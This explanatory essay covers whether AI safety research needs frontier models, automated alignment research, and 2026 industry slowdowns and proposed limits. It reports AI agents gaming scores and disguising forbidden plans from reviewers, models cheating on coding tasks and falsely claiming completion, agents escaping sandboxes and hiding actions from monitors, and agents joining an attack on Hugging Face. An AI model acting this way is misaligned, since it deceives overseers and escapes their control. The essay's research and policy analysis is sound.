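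Sam Altman made a similar case the same year in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called discussing safety and capability separately "a false dichotomy" and said OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. But he added that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress, and safety can fall further behind even when the two kinds of research help each other.

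Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this has happened. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all down*, also from 2023, he wrote that capability was running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Some critics go further and call the need for frontier models a convenient excuse for companies that want to build them anyway.

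### What 521 pieces of safety research needed

If safety research generally needs frontier models, published work should show it. A 2026 analysis covered 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each one's central result depended on frontier capability. It scored 477 of them and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

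| Score | What the central result needed | Example | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI model | A mathematical definition of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what was intended | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models | A defence against unforeseen faults, tested on Llama 2 7B | 52.0% |
| 3 | Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones improved the work | A study of models that blackmail people in simulated companies | 32.9% |
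| 4 | A frontier model | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about written safety rules | 2.7% |

Using a frontier model was not enough for a paper to score 4. The blackmail study tested several of the best models of 2025 but scored 3 because it found the same behaviour in weaker ones.

Only 13 papers scored 4, while 64.4% scored 1 or 2. This is strong evidence that safety research doesn't usually need the most capable models, though stronger models improved about a third of the work.

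Highly cited papers depended more on capable models. Among the 96 scored papers in the top quarter by citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model, 47.9% benefited from stronger models, and 44.8% scored 1 or 2. Citations are only a rough guide to importance, and a paper from a famous company may be cited more regardless of its quality. Frontier developers contributed to 36% of the papers with known affiliations but 52% of the highly cited ones.

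The scores are approximate. When the analyst scored ten papers by hand, only five scores matched the language model's. The other five differed by one point, and none of these disagreements involved a 4. In a separate check on 100 papers, just 5% were placed in the top category, even though the instructions deliberately favoured finding dependence. The finding that few papers needed a frontier model is therefore more reliable than the exact share that benefited from a stronger model.

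### What the record can't show

These figures can't show what researchers would have done with better access to models. Most researchers outside AI companies can't examine a frontier model's internal workings or study it before release, so they tend to choose questions that smaller models can answer. Their reliance on smaller models therefore doesn't show that they have no use for frontier models. The analysis also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably most common.

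Many of the weaker models in these papers also exist only because of earlier progress in capability. Before 2023, 88% of the scored work needed no model or only a weaker one. That share fell to 61% in 2023, after capable chatbots arrived, and has changed little since. Safety researchers evidently benefited from the earlier progress, even if they rarely need the latest model.

This distinction matters for proposals to pause development, because a pause would still leave researchers all the models that already exist. Its effect would depend on the subject:

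| Subject | Scores in the analysis | Likely effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | All 43 papers scored 1 or 2 | Very little |
| Interpretability | 86.5% of 104 papers scored 1 or 2 | Little |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 62.5% scored 3 | No new abilities to study, but time to catch up on existing models |
| Control and monitoring | 8.9% scored 4, the highest share of any subject | Slower progress on containing stronger models |

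Control research depends most on capable models because it is hard to test a monitor with a model too weak to get past it. Yet even most control papers didn't need a frontier model.

### AI systems that do safety research

More capable models can also do some of the research themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help build their successors. Its agents outperformed human researchers on one problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

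*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study that followed in August, had agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see the scores and build on each other's methods.

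For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the new method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raised a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 70%, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the result on one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

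Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

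The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved every test, but a second attempt might have fixed that. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck would have helped it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the highest-scoring method would look about eight points better than it really was.

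Anthropic also tried a harder case, in which a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only those ten faults.

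The study's main limitation is that all ten faults were well known and already had tests. An agent can't improve a score for a fault that nobody has discovered. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and agents couldn't try 150 methods in two days if each took a week to test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training for other tasks.

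### When nobody supplies a score

A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles what it was built for. The agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each, plus computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

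They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up on them quickly and drew broad negative conclusions. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

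The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In 15 rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and only the one on personalities is close to safety research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers, and one experiment, repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. The results may not hold for newer models, which the team plans to test.

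The two studies are compatible. In Anthropic's study, people had already chosen the faults, found tests for them and decided what counted as success, so the agents only had to find a method that raised the score. In the other study, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they did this badly. Much safety research is of the second kind, including working out whether a new model has a fault nobody has seen before.

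### The slowest part of the work

How much AI speeds up a project depends on the parts it can't speed up. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share f of the work s times faster. That share now takes f/s, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 80% of the work 50 times faster, f is 0.8 and s is 50. The project takes 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.216 of its original time, so it is about 4.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

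| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI is 50 times faster | Overall gain if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

In some safety studies, slow work limits how much AI can speed up the whole study. Laboratory work took up 57 of the biology trial's 237 days, so if AI had done everything else instantly, the trial would have been only about 4.2 times as fast.

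In many other studies, the slow part is checking the results. Suppose a study takes ten weeks, eight for designing and running experiments and two for checking the results. If AI does the first part 50 times faster, the study takes just over two weeks, a speedup of about 4.6 times. But if AI's mistakes are harder to find and checking takes twice as long, the speedup drops to about 2.4 times. If checking takes five times as long, AI saves no time.

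Researchers could also use AI for the checking. If that raised the share of work that AI speeds up from 80% to 95%, the overall speedup would rise from 4.6 times to 14.5 times. Much of the possible benefit therefore depends on whether people can trust AI to check work done by AI.

### Capability research speeds up too

AI also helps companies make their models more capable. The same formula applies, but the share of work that AI can speed up may differ.

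Suppose a safety problem needs ten years of research at the current pace, and a model dangerous enough to require the solution is 12 years away. Safety researchers have two years to spare. If AI makes safety research 4.6 times faster and capability research 14.5 times faster, the solution takes 26 months but the model arrives in ten months, so the solution is 16 months too late.

Capability research may gain more from AI than safety research does. Companies can usually measure an improvement in ability quickly, so AI agents can try many ideas and keep what works. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers have no such direct measure, because they can't safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to cause serious harm to see what it does. They have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean.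 Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback is harder to get.

But capability research also has slow parts, such as long training runs that need scarce computing power. If AI made only 60% of the work 50 times faster, capability research as a whole would be just 2.4 times faster. In the same example, the dangerous model would be almost five years away and the safety solution still 26 months away, which leaves more time to spare than before.

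Nobody has reliable figures for these shares. METR has estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, but no comparable estimate appears to exist for safety research. Without one, claims that AI will help safety keep up are mostly guesses about which kind of research has the larger slow part.

### Why the field can't wait for AI

One response is to make AI good enough at alignment research and then let it solve the remaining problems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued against this in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), using graphs that he drew from intuition. In his view, models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes.

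Barak expects progress in alignment to come from many rounds of experiments, not from one clever idea that a sufficiently able AI could supply. He thinks AI can help with the experiments but won't be a "magic bullet". Waiting for a solution is also dangerous because companies keep using AI for increasingly important work, including capability research, and an accident could happen before the solution arrives.

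He is more hopeful about using models to monitor each other. People can no longer supervise everything AI systems do, but he saw no very significant scheming or collusion between models, so one model could still watch another. He warned that this needed constant checking. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part together in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack makes it look less safe to assume that a model assigned as a monitor wouldn't cover for another, though it doesn't prove that one would.

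### Trusting research by systems that may not deserve trust

Using AI for safety research can be circular. People do this research to find out whether AI systems are trustworthy, but to believe the results they may already have to trust the AI system that produced them.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. The obvious danger is sabotage, in which a model deliberately makes its successor look safe, but they argue that the research could mislead people even if no model intends it to. The plan requires some judgements that people often get wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in real use. Models trained to win people's approval will learn to produce answers that look right, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss.

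AI can also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be one in ten billion. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

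Human researchers make mistakes and share assumptions too, and in most sciences later work corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people may discover a mistake about a very capable model only after it has caused a catastrophe. This is a good reason for caution about the final judgement that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to letting AI write code or try training methods, because people can check those results against tests they chose beforehand.

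The evidence on honesty so far is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two main runs, and the agents readily gave up attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't notice it.

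The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that was caught. The monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Any blind spot they shared would make the figure too low. A model from another company might catch more, although models trained on similar data can still miss the same cheating.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI's help. If the second team missed a third of the planted errors, its approval of other AI-written research would deserve much less confidence. The experiment would reveal little about kinds of errors that nobody had thought to plant.

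## Slowing development so that research can catch up

If AI speeds up capability research as much as safety research, safety researchers won't catch up by working faster. The alternative is for developers to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, and their chief executives now want limits on the pace of the whole industry.

### What each kind of slowing holds back

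The table lists five ways to slow development, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it holds back | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Public use of a new model | Use inside the company, and work on the next model |
| Restricting access | Use by the general public | Use by the company and selected customers |
| Pausing some training | One model, or one kind of training | Other research, and sales of existing products |
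| Agreeing common limits | Models above an agreed level, at every company that takes part | Everything below that level |
| Halting | All training of new frontier models | Use and study of existing models |

Delaying a release or restricting access protects the public from a new model's faults, but the company can still use the model, including to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from the public wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

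Restrictions can also be short-lived. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model in April because it was so good at finding flaws in software, then released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the company.

No leading developer has halted AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

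### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Company | What it stopped | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | April, for about a month | Resumed with a new review process |
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Until 28 August | Resumed |
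| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Announced on 28 September | A later version came out by late November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to at least January | Still on hold in early December |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November | On hold until it gets better at detecting misuse |

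Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August slowdown. Axios reported the two-week pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted.

The September pause lasted 11 days. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network before it resumed training.

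Even a short pause can therefore produce useful security work. But OpenAI apparently decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training restarted, the two groups still hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

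OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause because the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). By late November the company had released Astra 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*), so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a new Astra.

Anthropic's current delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and gains most of its basic abilities. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if security and alignment aren't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

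One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker said that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to doubt this. In late October, before Amodei's essay, it disclosed a delay of more than a month and gave the same security reason, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But the company released two new models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet affected its products.

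### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

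Nine months later, in November, Anthropic delayed its next model, although Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was more cautious than Anthropic's policy seems to require. But a pledge matters most when a company would rather not stop, and outsiders now have less to hold Anthropic to in that situation.

### From a staff letter to a draft law

In July, more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that had circulated among staff at the leading companies. According to the AI Daily Brief, the letter argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that this could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures at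 Meta and Google DeepMind. These leaders may be right that they can't slow down alone, but it is also convenient for them to believe this.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said this meant giving companies time to make their models safe, not halting training.

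His November essay turned part of this into an outline for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks before each frontier training run. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, which may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait does not apply to safety work.

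The wait is meant to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If each new model needs the previous one's help, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. New generations now take months, so a 14-day wait slows development only a little. It would slow development much more if AI could build its successor in a week. However, a company could keep using its older models during the wait, so the rule delays only the newest model's contribution.

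Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November, relies on an agreed measurement. Developers would promise not to train models beyond a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Pachocki's common limits |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A dangerous test result, or a new frontier model that is ready to help with research | Reaching the agreed limit |
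| What it measures | Specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons | How well a model predicts text, along with other measurements |
| What lets work continue | Approval, or the end of the waiting period | A milestone, such as a better way to monitor models |
| Who verifies it | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What makes it binding | Law | Agreement between companies |

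OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed common limits on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

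### Limiting how well models predict text

Pachocki wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then

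log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own software code, where a lower score means better predictions. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% and 40%. A newer model that scored about 0.76 (47%) began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%), but doesn't know what they will be.

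He argues that perplexity will remain informative when today's benchmarks have become too easy. He also thinks AI could discover much better pretraining methods as early as 2027, and that alignment research probably won't keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply no matter how much of the work AI had done.

But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki himself acknowledges that it ignores gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, compared perplexity with an index of general ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

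| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He prefers combining several measures, including tests of ability after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a model helps build its successor.

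Computing power, the usual alternative for setting limits, has problems too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity could therefore be a useful part of a limit, but Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using it alone.

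### Why each company prefers to continue

A simple game shows why companies might keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower race. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or continue. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by continuing, because it takes B's customers. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

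A law can change this by penalising a company that continues. A penalty of 2 reduces A's payoffs for continuing from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, so slowing is now better in both cases. But the penalty only works if the company is likely enough to pay it. If regulators catch only a quarter of violations, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the 1 that a company gains by continuing. The fine also has to be large enough. California's maximum of $1 million would mean little to Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares. A company would find it much harder to ignore the power to block a model, which Amodei wants regulators to have.

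Verification can help even without a penalty, because it lets each company slow down on condition that the other does too. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, an agreement lasts 12 months, and a company that discovers cheating goes back to full speed for the remaining months. Keeping the agreement earns 3 × 12 = 36. If discovery takes k months, cheating from the start earns

4k + (12 − k) = 12 + 3k,

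which is more than 36 only if k is greater than 8. Embedded evaluators who noticed within weeks would remove most of the temptation. But if discovery took two months, cheating would pay once fewer than three months remained, and a company that expected this would have a reason to cheat first. An agreement that lasts until developers reach a milestone, as Pachocki proposes, avoids a fixed final month.

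The game also assumes that a company gains by continuing while the other slows. If its executives think an unsafe model could ruin them too, that payoff might be 2 instead of 4. A would then prefer to slow if B slowed, but still to continue if B continued. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, A's average payoff is 3p for slowing and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, for continuing, so slowing is better when p is more than one half. Trust between the companies can decide the outcome in this version, whereas it made no difference in the original game.

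Some of what OpenAI has said fits the second version. Its leaders write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They also say that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. But a company that planned to keep racing could easily make the same statements.

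Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks mistrust weakens Anthropic's strategy of setting an example. In a letter to former colleagues, he wrote that when a company has alienated its rivals, "it is difficult to lead them by example". EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he also criticised Amodei for what he saw as a dismissive reference to a major safety disclosure by OpenAI.

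Amodei replies, in effect, that rivals don't need to like Anthropic to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI also quickly matched his promise to admit embedded evaluators. But a company gives up far less by adopting these practices than by stopping training on a new model. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI issued a statement that proposed common limits but no matching delay. Setting an example probably works for measures that require little sacrifice, but those that require a large one need trust backed by verification, or a law.

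### What slowing would cost

Amodei makes a good case for the benefits that a slowdown would postpone. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a year's delay would lead to many more deaths.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe at the start would destroy them all. A year's delay would lose one-fiftieth of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it made the catastrophe less likely by more than about two percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm of the catastrophe itself, which would justify a longer delay. It also counts the whole year's benefits as lost, although people could still use existing models for medical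 research during the delay.

### Rivals abroad

Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei hopes that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. If only American companies slowed, a delay of that length could erase their lead.

His answer is to slow China down as well, by limiting exports of advanced chips and better protecting American models from theft and copying, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. *America First*, by mtslive, goes further and suggests that the United States could slow down alone, because no other country can produce a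 frontier model.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the American and Chinese governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development, since both have reason to fear losing control of AI. But limiting China's access to chips, which would help keep it from overtaking the United States during an American slowdown, also makes it harder to negotiate a slowdown with China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

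Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause include competition with China, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two would still apply if China joined a pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he thinks a pause is impractical or wrong in itself.

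### A president who doesn't want to slow down

President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A company can still pause on its own, but an industry-wide slowdown is much harder without the government. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that competition law may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when doing so is clearly beneficial. An agreement between rivals to delay their products could look like a cartel. Congress could legalize such agreements or impose a common limit, but Trump could veto the bill.

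His refusal still leaves some room for smaller steps. Altman says the voluntary White House accord commits AI companies to develop safety standards, which could include discussions about perplexity. Trump's government has set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither step slows AI development yet, but both could make a later agreement easier to verify.

### Whether the time would go to safety research

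Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to show the faults that worry him now, so researchers couldn't have used the time well. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, which gives researchers much more to study.

Companies might still spend the extra time on other things. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Together they may make up only about 3% of its more than 5,000 employees, though a larger share of its researchers and engineers. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems. OpenAI spent its September pause mainly on containment. This work is valuable, but much of it makes models harder to steal or easier to contain, and doesn't show whether they would behave well if they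 got out.

Capability research also continues during a partial pause. If Anthropic finds better training methods in its smaller experiments before January, its next model could arrive six weeks late and be more capable than the one it had planned for November. Safety researchers would then have gained less than six weeks.

A limit tied to a milestone deals with this better than a fixed six-week delay, which ends whether or not safety researchers have learned anything. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company that neglected monitoring research would have to remain below the limit, so its executives would have a commercial reason to fund that research. They would also have a reason to declare the milestone reached too early, so someone other than the companies would have to judge whether they had met it.
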